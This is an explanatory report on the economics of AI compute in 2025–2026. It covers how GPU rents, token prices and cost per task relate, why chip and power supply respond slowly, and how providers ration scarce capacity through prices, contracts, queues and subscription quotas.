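# Compute Scarcity and AI Prices: How Price Rises Ration Capacity and Whether Open-Weight Models Cap Them

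## Three prices: a chip-hour, a token and a finished task

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. They run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Most companies that use the models do not own the chips and pay someone else to run the models for them. What they pay depends on three prices.

GPU rent is the price of using one chip for one hour, in dollars per GPU-hour. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of a word, and sellers quote its price in dollars per million tokens. The cost of a finished task is everything a customer spends on a piece of work, such as correcting a program, including failed attempts. One of these prices can rise while another falls, so a claim that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive is unclear unless we know which price it refers to.

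### From a request to chip time

A developer first trains a model by running a great deal of text through many chips while software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Compute is the chip time used for training and inference.

Business customers mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Suppose a firm's software sends a long contract and asks for a summary. Software on the receiving side splits the text into tokens. The GPU processes all the input tokens in one pass through the model, then generates the summary one token at a time, with a new pass for each. An output token therefore takes more chip time than an input token. The results of the first pass can stay in memory, so if the next request opens with the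 same contract, the GPU doesn't have to process that text again. The repeated text then counts as cached input.

One GPU serves many requests at once. Larger batches produce more tokens per second of chip time, but every customer waits longer for an answer. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates how many GPU-seconds a token takes for each batch size and number of GPUs, then multiplies that by an hourly rent. The resulting curve runs from fast, expensive answers to slow, cheap ones, so a model's cost per token depends on how fast it answers.

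### Who sells what

Four kinds of business stand between the chip and the customer, and some companies are in more than one. Chip owners rent out GPUs by the hour. Hosts run models on chips they own or rent and sell access by the token. Developers train the models. Marketplaces give customers access to many models and hosts in one place.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google own chips and host models, and Google also develops models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells access to them on its own platform and through all three companies' clouds. Specialist hosts such as Together AI mostly run models that other companies have made available to everyone.

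Whether they may do so depends on the developer. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, subject to a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its models this way. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 90 hosts in December 2025, up from 27 at the start of that year, and more than 20 of them sometimes offered the same open-weight model. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's contracted partners.

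Instead of buying tokens, a company can also run an open-weight model itself. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of the cost of using language models in security work, calculates the bill in this case as the number of GPUs times the hourly cost of each times the number of hours. The bill is the same whether the chips are busy or idle.

### How sellers bill tokens

Sellers charge separately for new input, cached input and output. Many models also generate reasoning tokens, intermediate text produced before the final answer, which sellers charge for too. The prices roughly follow the chip time involved. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its list prices per million tokens were $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*).

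The charge for a request is the number of tokens of each kind times the price of that kind. Here is what a request of 100,000 input tokens would cost at those prices, if nine tenths of the input were already in the cache:

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 10,000 | $5.00 | $0.050 |
| Cached input | 90,000 | $0.50 | $0.045 |
| Output | 1,000 | $30.00 | $0.030 |
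| Total | 101,000 | | $0.125 |

The customer paid about $1.24 per million tokens, although the list prices are $5 and $30 for everything except cached text. Without caching, the same request would have cost $0.53, or about $5.25 per million.

Requests of this shape are now common. AI agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task in steps, usually resend the earlier instructions, files and results at each step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the annual report of a large marketplace for models, found that the average request from an agent in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request that looked like a person's. Input made up 99 percent of the agents' tokens.

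The average price paid per token is total spending divided by total tokens, so it depends on what people buy as well as on what sellers charge. If one model costs $5 per million tokens and another costs $0.50, customers who split their tokens equally between them pay an average of $2.75 per million. If the cheaper model's share rises to nine tenths of all tokens, the average drops to $0.95, although neither price has changed. *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, cautions that the 84 percent fall in OpenRouter's average during 2026 does not mean an 84 percent cut in every model's list price.

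The price at fixed capability, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance, shows whether AI of that quality has become cheaper. It can fall steeply while the average price paid stays the same, because customers may keep moving to better, more expensive models.

### Supply, demand and elasticity

Supply is the amount sellers offer at each price, and demand is the amount buyers want at each price. When buyers want more than is available, some of them go without. Economists use "rationing" to mean any method of deciding who does, whether by price, queue, quota or refusal.

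The marginal cost of a token is the cost of processing one more. It sets the efficient price, as Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* explains, though companies maximizing profit will usually combine token prices with subscriptions, prepaid credits or minimum spending. For a host, marginal cost depends heavily on how busy its chips are. An extra token on a half-idle GPU costs little more than the electricity. Once all its GPUs are full, the host must rent another or make another customer wait, and GPU rent becomes part of the cost of the extra token.

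A price floor is the lowest price a seller can sustain given its costs. A price cap is the highest price it can charge before buyers leave for a substitute. Here, both terms refer to limits set by costs and competition, though elsewhere they often refer to legal limits.

Elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to price:

elasticity = − (percentage change in quantity bought) ÷ (percentage change in price)

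The minus sign makes the result positive, since quantity normally rises when price falls. Percentages behave awkwardly when changes are large, as they have been for tokens, and economists then use logarithms:

elasticity = − ln(new quantity ÷ old quantity) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price)

If the price of a token halves and customers buy twice as many tokens, the elasticity is 1 and spending stays the same. If they buy four times as many, the elasticity is 2 and spending doubles. If they buy only one and a half times as many, the elasticity is about 0.58 and spending falls by a quarter.

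An elasticity of 1 is the threshold for chip demand as well as for revenue. If hosts learn to serve twice as many tokens per GPU-hour and halve their prices, they will need more GPU-hours than before only if customers more than double the tokens they buy, which requires an elasticity above 1. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when more efficient use of a resource raises its total use, as William Stanley Jevons described for coal in nineteenth-century Britain. The claim that cheaper AI will need more chips depends on this effect. Growth in token use is not enough to prove the claim, because token use rises when prices fall at any elasticity above zero.

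### From the rent of a chip to the cost of a token

A simple identity connects GPU rent to the cost of a token:

cost per million tokens = GPU rent per hour ÷ millions of tokens served per GPU-hour

If a GPU rents for $4 an hour and serves 10 million tokens in that hour, a million tokens cost $0.40. If the rent doubles to $8 but throughput, the number of tokens served per hour, quadruples to 40 million, a million tokens cost $0.20. The cost per token has halved without anyone selling at a loss. Token costs fall whenever throughput grows by a larger factor than rent.

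Throughput can rise because the host moves to a newer chip, its software makes better use of the old one, or the model needs fewer calculations per token. NVIDIA, the chip maker, uses the same formula to promote its newer hardware. For DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, it compares an older chip at $1.41 an hour and 90 tokens a second with a newer one at $2.65 an hour and 6,000 tokens a second. NVIDIA puts the cost per million tokens at $4.20 on the older chip and $0.12 on the newer one.

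These are a seller's figures for one model, and the 35-fold gain may not carry over to others. NVIDIA drew on a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose definition, *Cost per million tokens*, lists what must match before two such costs can be compared: the kind of request, the speed at which answers arrive, the share of text in the cache and the share of time the chip is in use. It also matters whether a figure counts all tokens or only output tokens.

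The usual cost calculation divides the number of tokens by the chip's highest throughput, which assumes the chip is never idle. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90 percent accept only the model's name and the number of tokens, so users cannot account for idle time. If customers send the $4-an-hour GPU from the example only 2.5 million tokens an hour, its tokens cost $1.60 per million to produce, four times what the usual calculation gives.

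The identity also gives a cost, not a price. For Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, *Inference economics of language models* puts the markup over GPU rental at less than a factor of two, assuming a rent of $2 an hour. Outsiders can make that estimate because they can download the model and see how many calculations it needs. They cannot do this for a closed model whose size is secret, so a cut in its price may reflect either higher throughput or a thinner margin.

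### The cost of a finished task

Customers want work done, and tokens are only what they buy to get it:

cost of a finished task = tokens per task × price per token + cost of failures

A job that takes 200,000 tokens costs $1 on a model priced at $5 per million tokens. If a model priced at $1 per million needs 2 million tokens for the same job, the job costs $2 despite the lower token price. Failures add the cost of the tokens used in failed attempts and of the time people spend finding and fixing mistakes, which may cost more than the tokens.

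An agent's conversation can cost far more than a person's even when its tokens are cheaper. In the week of November 9, 2026, OpenRouter customers running agents paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens, while customers whose use looked human paid $0.41. But an agent's conversation averaged 112 turns in October, and a person's averaged 6. If each turn is one request of average size, the agent's conversation uses about 9.7 million tokens and costs $1.16, while the person's uses about 21,000 tokens and costs less than one cent. These are rough estimates made by multiplying averages, and the agent has presumably done much more work for the money.

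Developers know that buyers compare models by cost per task. When OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent in July 2026, it published a chart of quality against cost per task. Woolf reproduces the chart and observes that Luna would have lost the comparison to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price.

### OpenRouter and the limits of its data

Much of the evidence on what customers pay comes from the OpenRouter marketplace. Developers can use it to send requests to hundreds of models through one API. Where several hosts offer the same model, OpenRouter can pick one by price or speed. It makes most of its money from a fee on credit purchases, which Demirer and colleagues put at 5.5 percent. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026).

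OpenRouter's report covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026. Few other public sources show prices and quantities together across competing developers. But the paid-token data, from which OpenRouter calculates average prices and elasticities, leave a good deal out, and EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) lists the exclusions:

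- subscriptions, such as a flat monthly fee for a chat assistant;
- purchases that customers make directly from a developer;
- free models;
- customers' own keys, where a customer uses OpenRouter's system but pays the developer under a separate account;
- OpenRouter's internal accounts and traffic from resellers.

Many of the largest buyers are therefore missing. YipitData, a market data company, treats big firms that buy through cloud companies as a separate market from the developers and startups on OpenRouter. Its panel of such firms spends about $20 billion a year on cloud services. The investor and writer Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, also calls OpenRouter a slice of the market, though a large one, used mostly by developers who want the newest models.

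The customers who remain probably change models more quickly than most, since a marketplace makes switching easy. A firm with a yearly contract and staff trained on one developer's tools will take longer to move when a cheaper model appears, so OpenRouter's average prices may fall sooner and further than prices in the market as a whole. Its token counts also do not measure compute. A small model needs much less chip time per token than a large one, so a shift from large models to small ones can raise the number of tokens while GPU-hours hardly change.

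In 2026, GPU rents rose for most of the year while the average price paid per token on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found the same divergence in other data and interpreted it as the industry selling further below cost. The identity is consistent with that interpretation, but it is equally consistent with each chip serving many more tokens or customers moving to cheaper models.

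## Why the supply of compute responds slowly, and what energy has to do with it

Higher GPU rents give companies a reason to install more chips, but getting new chips running takes months or years. Manufacturers have to make the processors and memory, builders have to put up a data centre, a grid operator has to connect it, and someone has to pay for most of this in advance. Rents can therefore climb for a long time before more chips are available.

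The stock of chips keeps growing because companies placed orders a year or more ago, but today's rental prices have almost no effect on supply over the next few months.

### How long new capacity takes

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that studies energy markets and advises governments. These lead times come from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026):

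| What new capacity may require | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| A new chip factory | about 2 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines, for an on-site power plant | about 5 years |
| A grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places |

The waits overlap, so the longest one determines when a data centre opens. A company that applied for its grid connection years ago may need only servers, which arrive sooner. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, buyers in early 2026 had to wait until June or July for Blackwell chips, then NVIDIA's newest generation. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

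The scarcest part of the supply chain has changed over time. In 2025 it was packaging, the last step of chip production, in which the manufacturer encloses the silicon in a casing that supplies power and carries off heat. From the second half of that year it was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

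The memory shortage also delayed new capacity by making servers more expensive. When memory prices jumped in January 2026, server makers raised their own prices by much more than the extra cost of components. Although GPU rents were rising at the time, SemiAnalysis found that some operators then postponed or abandoned new clusters because higher server prices had reduced their expected returns.

Financing takes time as well. A cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. The IEA expects the world to invest $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030. The largest cloud companies used to pay for their data centres mostly with cash generated by their businesses. In 2026 the leading operators plan to spend $715 billion, which will absorb almost all of that cash, so they are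 borrowing more.

Lenders want to know what a data centre will earn over the whole life of a loan, and they can infer little about that from a few months of high rents. Specialist GPU rental companies, known as neoclouds, often sign a customer for four or five years and then borrow against the contract for the same period. Shareholders were also cautious in early 2026, when shares of neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius traded near the bottom of their recent range while rents were rising. SemiAnalysis attributes this to a lasting expectation that the industry will end up with too many chips.

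### What it costs to run an installed chip

Once a chip is in place, its main running cost is electricity. SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, a Blackwell model, so each GPU accounts for about 2 kilowatts. If electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour:

electricity per GPU-hour = 2 kW × 1 hour × $0.08 per kWh = $0.16

For a chip that rents for $6 an hour, electricity costs about $0.16, or 2.7 percent of the rent. If cooling and other equipment bring the total power draw to 3 kilowatts, the cost rises to $0.24, or 4 percent. Even free electricity would lower the cost of a token by only a few percent, and a host could save as much with software that produces 3 or 4 percent more tokens per GPU-hour.

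Expensive electricity makes little difference for the same reason. In 2026 the war in the Middle East disrupted natural gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. If a data centre's electricity price doubled, a GPU-hour would cost 16 cents more. The increase matters more when rents are low, since it is 8 percent of a $2 rent.

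The same proportions hold across the whole industry. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which would cost about $39 billion at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The leading operators plan capital spending of about 18 times that amount for 2026.

### What it costs to add a chip

At 2 kilowatts per GPU, the IEA's construction costs come to $80,000 to $100,000 per GPU, including its share of the building and power equipment. SemiAnalysis puts the usual yearly return on long rental contracts in the teens. To earn 15 percent a year over a five-year contract, the owner needs about $2.70 to $3.40 per GPU for every hour of the contract, before paying for electricity or staff. This estimate is rough because the building will outlast the chips, which lowers the required rate, and any idle hours raise it.

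Adding a chip therefore costs around $3 an hour, while running an existing one costs perhaps 20 or 30 cents, including something for staff and repairs. At rents between those two figures, nobody would build a new data centre, but every owner would keep their existing one running.

Suppose an owner has spent $80,000 per GPU and owes investors about $24,000 a year on it. If the rent falls to $1.50 an hour, renting out the chip brings in about $11,700 a year after electricity. That leaves the owner about $12,000 short, compared with $24,000 if the chip is switched off. The owner will therefore keep renting it out, and will accept an even lower rent rather than leave it idle.

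The market behaved this way in 2025. Neoclouds had plenty of chips and competed to rent them out before a newer generation arrived. The rent for an H100, an older NVIDIA chip, fell to $1.70 an hour on one-year contracts in October. An H100 should rent for less than a Blackwell chip because it is less productive, but $1.70 was still many times the hourly cost of its electricity.

A supply curve shows how much sellers offer at each price. For GPU-hours over a few months, the curve is nearly flat at the running cost until every chip is busy, and then nearly vertical. While some chips are idle, rents can fall a long way before any owner withdraws a chip. Once demand exceeds the available chips, a higher rent adds hardly any supply, so rents rise until some customers give up. One of the few ways owners can respond quickly is to keep old chips in service longer, which higher rents make worthwhile.

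Supply responds much more to price over several years than in the short run, because investors will build if they expect rents to stay above the full cost of a new chip. But adding capacity costs more when everyone builds at once. In early 2026, neoclouds hurried to buy hardware before prices rose further, and their orders helped push prices up.

### How many tokens the installed chips can produce

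The number of chips may be nearly fixed, but the number of tokens they can produce depends on the model, the length of the requests and how many customers share each chip. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the total number of tokens. It assumed that all the Blackwell GPUs NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, would run Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It also assumed that the GPUs would sit in racks of 72 and that every user would receive at least 35 tokens a second.

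For each rack, Epoch AI calculated how long the chips need for arithmetic and how long they need to move data in and out of memory. If a rack serves B users at once, and each of them sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, the times in milliseconds for the older Blackwell model are:

arithmetic = 1.5 × B

moving data = 869 + 0.5 × B

The rack can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the batch takes as long as the slower of the two. Most of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the model's weights from memory 1,000 times, once for each output token, and this takes the same time for one user as for hundreds. The rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 869. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

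Real racks are slower, because software is imperfect and chips lose time communicating. Epoch AI corrected for this with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to share the newer model's basic design. In the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their stated memory speed, and lost another 5 milliseconds at each step. This lowered the estimate for one rack to 400,000 output tokens a second. At that rate, electricity costs less than one cent per million output tokens, while Moonshot charged $4.

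The result for all 3.4 million GPUs was 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. Longer requests reduce output because the chips compare each new token with all the earlier ones, repeatedly rereading a longer record of them from memory.

Epoch AI estimates that capacity for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 11 percent a month, as companies install more and better chips. It had no direct measure of demand, so it used proxies. The number of tokens Google processes grew about tenfold in a year, and so did one estimate of the tokens processed by all providers. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI looked at heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend $300 a day on tokens. If every software engineer who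 uses AI daily used it as intensively as people at those companies, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

We can calculate from these figures when demand would overtake capacity, if demand kept growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold:

| Input tokens per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | Crossover if demand starts at 4 billion | Crossover if demand starts at 200 million |
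|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 18 months | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 4.5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 500 million | already past | 10 months |

The estimated dates range from already past to more than four years away, so the estimate is much better evidence of the direction of change than of its timing. Epoch AI calls its own figures highly uncertain. It does not know how large the models behind current demand are, whether small or large models account for the growth, or how much longer requests have become. Prices also changed during the period, which affected demand. The estimate leaves out gains from better software and smaller models. It is further weakened by its benchmark runs, the largest of which used far fewer chips than a full rack.

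The tenfold growth is also hard to interpret because Google's figure counts tokens served, which cannot grow faster than capacity for long unless each chip produces more of them. If hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold and tokens tenfold, hosts got about three times as many tokens from the same capacity, through smaller models, better software or less idle time. The proxies therefore partly measure how quickly models became more efficient to run, and they do not show that demand for large models at a constant price grew tenfold.

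The estimate understates total capacity because it counts only Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. But it overstates how much of the Blackwell capacity is available to users, because it assumes every chip answers requests when developers also use many of them for training. It also treats each request as a single exchange. The average agent request on OpenRouter falls between Epoch AI's two longer cases, and the host may already have most of its text in the cache, so the chips can probably serve more agents than the longest case implies.

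### Electricity as a limit on the number of chips

A chip cannot run without a power connection. If an installed GPU could rent for $6 an hour, its owner would lose about $4,400 in rent for each month it waits for power. Paying double for electricity would add only about $117 a month. Paying double for three years would therefore cost less than waiting another month, which explains why data centre developers accept more expensive power if they can get it sooner.

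More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including data centres, solar and wind farms, and batteries, are stuck in grid connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term. Under a flexible connection, a data centre might get power earlier if it agrees to use less when the grid is under strain.

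Developers in the United States are also planning their own gas power plants. To supply a data centre reliably, these plants need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre's demand. Gas turbines are in short supply, and orders for them rose 70 percent in 2025. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, demand from AI data centres also swings quickly, which can strain on-site gas plants. Only about a fifth of the planned US projects had started clearing land or building when the IEA checked them by satellite. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

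Data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50 percent more. The IEA projects that data centres' total use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, when it would be about 3 percent of the world's electricity, and that use by AI data centres will triple. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 in a scenario based on governments' stated policies. Energy use per AI task is falling quickly, so these totals also depend on how much more people use AI as it gets cheaper.

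Companies have announced much more than this. The November report counts 93 large AI data centres with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). That is roughly the United Kingdom's peak electricity demand, and would power about 25 million GPUs at 2 kilowatts each. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak (Eastmoney, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026). The IEA does not expect companies to complete all of these projects, and it considers the faster growth scenarios less likely in the near term because of the bottlenecks.

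If the IEA is right, the growth that Epoch AI measured will probably slow. The capacity of the largest AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, or about doubled each year. Better chips would then account for the rest of Epoch AI's 3.4-fold annual growth, a factor of about 1.6 a year. But if electricity use triples between 2025 and 2030, it will grow only about 25 percent a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the capacity to run a model of fixed size would double each year instead of more than tripling. This estimate is rough because it combines figures for different sets of data centres.

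Morales concludes that power grids, not chips, are the bottleneck. This is more convincing for the end of the decade than for early 2026. If power had been scarcer than chips, chips would have piled up waiting for grid connections and their suppliers would have struggled to raise prices. Instead, memory stocks fell to three weeks of supply and server prices jumped. Memory makers can open new factories in about two years, while a grid connection can take five to ten, so power is likely to become the tighter limit once the memory shortage eases.

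## How a price rise rations scarce capacity

The number of installed chips hardly changes over a few months, so if customers want more chip time than exists, some must go without. Sellers can decide who by raising the price. Customers who value the chip time at less than the new price then drop out or switch to a smaller model. The price stops rising once the remaining customers want only as much as the chips can provide, which economists call market clearing.

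### An example with three groups of buyers

Suppose several competing neoclouds own 1,000 GPUs between them and charge $2 an hour. Three groups of customers want the chips, and an hour on one GPU is worth a different amount to each group:

| Customers | GPUs wanted | Value of a GPU-hour to them |
|---|---|---|
| Software firms running coding agents | 500 | $12 |
| Shops running customer-service assistants | 350 | $5 |
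| Publishers labelling old photographs | 600 | $3 |

At $2 an hour, buyers want 1,450 GPUs, 450 more than are available, so the neoclouds raise the rent. Demand stays the same at $2.50, because even the publishers still gain 50 cents an hour on each GPU. At $3 the publishers gain nothing, and they give up 450 of the GPUs they wanted and keep 150. The software firms and the shops get all they asked for, and the market clears.

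Competition keeps the rent from going higher. At $4 the publishers would leave and 150 chips would stand idle, so their owners would cut the rent to rent them out. A single company that owned all 1,000 GPUs could earn more by charging $12 and leaving half of them switched off. The argument that price puts scarce chips to their best use therefore depends on no seller controlling the supply.

The neoclouds could instead have kept the rent at $2 and allocated the chips by lottery. Each group would then have received about 69 percent of what it wanted, and the chips would have produced work worth about $6,600 an hour. At a rent of $3, they produce work worth $8,200 an hour, because photographs don't displace any of the software firms' work.

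Suppose the publishers can also use a smaller model. It needs a tenth of the chip time but makes more mistakes, so a batch of photographs is worth only $0.75 to them instead of $3. At a rent of $2, the large model leaves them $1.00 per batch after paying for the chip, and the small one leaves $0.55. At $2.50, both leave $0.50, so the publishers start to switch and the rent never reaches $3. They keep 100 batches on the large model and move 500 to the small one, where they need only 50 GPUs. All 1,000 chips are busy, everyone pays a lower rent than they would without the smaller model, and no one goes entirely without service.

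Epoch AI predicts the same pattern for the real market. If demand keeps outpacing capacity, it expects tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, with the largest models used mainly for work that justifies the price, such as coding. It also expects smaller models to improve quickly enough that people who switch won't necessarily lose capabilities they have today.

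### How large the rise has to be

The size of the rise depends on how fast demand and supply grow and on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose elasticity is the same at every price. The quantity that buyers want is then

quantity = A × price^(−e)

where e is the elasticity and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of users and how useful the models are. Suppose the market clears today at an old price. Over the next year A grows g-fold, which means that buyers would want g times as many tokens if the price stayed put. Supply grows s-fold. For the market to clear again, the new quantity wanted must equal the new supply:

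g × A × (new price)^(−e) = s × A × (old price)^(−e)

A cancels out, and rearranging gives

new price ÷ old price = (g ÷ s)^(1/e)

With Epoch AI's growth rates, tenfold for demand and 3.4-fold for capacity, g ÷ s is about 2.9. If sellers kept the price the same, customers would ask for 2.9 times as many tokens as the chips could produce, and about two thirds of requests would go unserved. The price needed to prevent that is 8.7 times the old one if e is 0.5, 2.5 times if e is 1.2, and 1.4 times if e is 3. The price has to rise much more when buyers respond weakly to it.

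These figures assume that each chip produces as many tokens at the end of the year as at the start. If better software and leaner models triple that number, supply grows 3 × 3.4 = 10.2-fold, slightly faster than demand, and the rise in the token price disappears:

| Elasticity | Token price, same tokens per chip | Token price, three times the tokens per chip | GPU rent, three times the tokens per chip |
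|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7 times the old price | 4 percent lower | 2.9 times the old rent |
| 1.2 | 2.5 times | 2 percent lower | 3.0 times |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 1 percent lower | 3.0 times |

The last column assumes that chips stay fully used and hosts' margins don't change, so rent is proportional to the token price times the tokens each chip produces. A GPU that produces three times as many tokens at almost the same price per token earns about three times as much an hour, and renters will bid the rent up to match.

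Without the gain in tokens per chip, the rent would rise by the same factor as the token price. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain cuts the increase in rent from 8.7-fold to 2.9-fold. At an elasticity of 1.2, it raises the increase from 2.5-fold to 3.0-fold, because cheaper tokens attract so many new buyers that chips become scarcer. This is the Jevons paradox, and the effect of the gain again changes direction at an elasticity of 1.

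The formula's result depends heavily on its inputs. Epoch AI's tenfold figure includes extra use that came from falling prices. If demand at a constant price had grown only sixfold, the price rise at an elasticity of 1.2 would be 1.6-fold instead of 2.5-fold. Elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant through an eightfold price rise. A customer who ignores a small increase in a small bill will look hard for alternatives when the bill becomes one of the company's largest expenses. The formula also assumes that price does all the rationing, but in 2026 it did only part.

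### Rationing by contract, queue and refusal

Hosts that rent GPUs on demand, without a contract, usually keep the same price for months, so when more customers come, the share of chips in use goes up while the price stays the same. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026. Customers who already had chips kept them even after price increases, since they might not get them back. Half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 older GPUs had none available. Some renters divided up their clusters and sublet the parts.

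Sellers without enough chips for every customer can also choose which customers to serve. They asked for longer contracts and larger prepayments, and picked start and end dates that suited their inventory. CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 percent in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal article reprinted in *AI's Computing Power Demand Exhausts Global Supply, Constraining Growth* (Low, 2026).

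Microsoft and other large cloud companies steered GPUs to their own teams and their biggest customers, according to The Information (2026). Eastmoney reports that a customer who wanted Blackwell chips from Microsoft had to rent at least 1,000 for at least a year. Customers for older chips waited weeks or months. Microsoft also tracked whether pay-as-you-go customers were using their servers and could withdraw access after a few idle hours. That rule makes hoarding harder, but it also penalises customers whose work comes in bursts.

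Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that by November 2026 the company's cloud business, AWS, had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and some for 2028, in remarks covered by InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). AWS keeps some capacity back for customers without long commitments, but engineers discussing Jassy's remarks reported trouble getting even ordinary servers on demand.

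AI developers also have to divide chips among their own projects, without a market price to allocate them. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told an interviewer that the company was making hard choices about "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute". Use of OpenAI's API had grown from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026. In the spring the company announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free chips for coding and business products. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reports that the app would close on April 26 and Sora's API in September.

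A company dividing up its own compute reasons much like a buyer facing a high price. Each GPU-hour that OpenAI used for Sora's videos was unavailable to coding customers who pay by the token. The more those customers will pay, the more each video costs the company in lost revenue, even though no department bills another. However, managers have to estimate this cost, and they may favour a project for other reasons.

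Some developers also release a model to only a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its newest model to about forty organisations. The investor Tunguz attributes this to both capacity and security. The limit is therefore weak evidence of a chip shortage, because a model considered too dangerous for general release would stay restricted even if chips were idle.

If a seller takes on more requests than it can serve and none of these methods holds them back, the service fails. This is the most wasteful way to ration, because an outage stops urgent and trivial work alike. Anthropic's API was available 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to April 8, according to the Journal, or about 23 hours of outages. Cloud companies typically promise 99.99 percent, or about 13 minutes of outages over the same period. The software company Retool preferred Anthropic's model for its agent product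 but moved to OpenAI's because of the outages.

### Why subscription sellers reach for quotas first

Once subscribers have paid their flat monthly fee, another request costs them nothing, so they have no reason to drop their least valuable uses when chips are short. Raising the fee doesn't change this, and it also tends to drive away the wrong people, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates.

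Suppose a company has 100 subscribers at $20 a month. Ninety are light users who each use $5 of chip time, and ten run agents all day and use $200 each. Revenue is $2,000 and the chip time costs $2,450, a loss of $450. If the company raises the fee to $25, the heavy users stay because the plan is still a bargain for them. If a third of the light users cancel, revenue falls to $1,750 but cost falls only to $2,300, so the loss grows to $550. If the company keeps the fee at $20 and caps each subscriber at $80 of chip time, cost falls to $1,250. The cap frees almost half of the chip time without affecting the light users.

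Raising fees would also be risky for the leading developers while they are competing for users, according to the Journal. Epoch AI observes that the major subscriptions have mostly kept the same nominal price, while developers have added more expensive tiers, such as a $200 ChatGPT plan alongside the $20 one.

Anthropic's measures in 2026 show how a seller can adjust quotas as capacity changes. Its subscribers get an allowance for each five-hour session and another for each week. From March 13 to 28, the company doubled the five-hour allowance outside peak hours, which *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. On March 26 it made sessions run out faster during peak hours but left the weekly allowance unchanged. An employee estimated that 7 percent of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. PiunikaWeb (2026)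 reported that the change affected Pro subscribers most and only about 2 percent of those on the most expensive plan.

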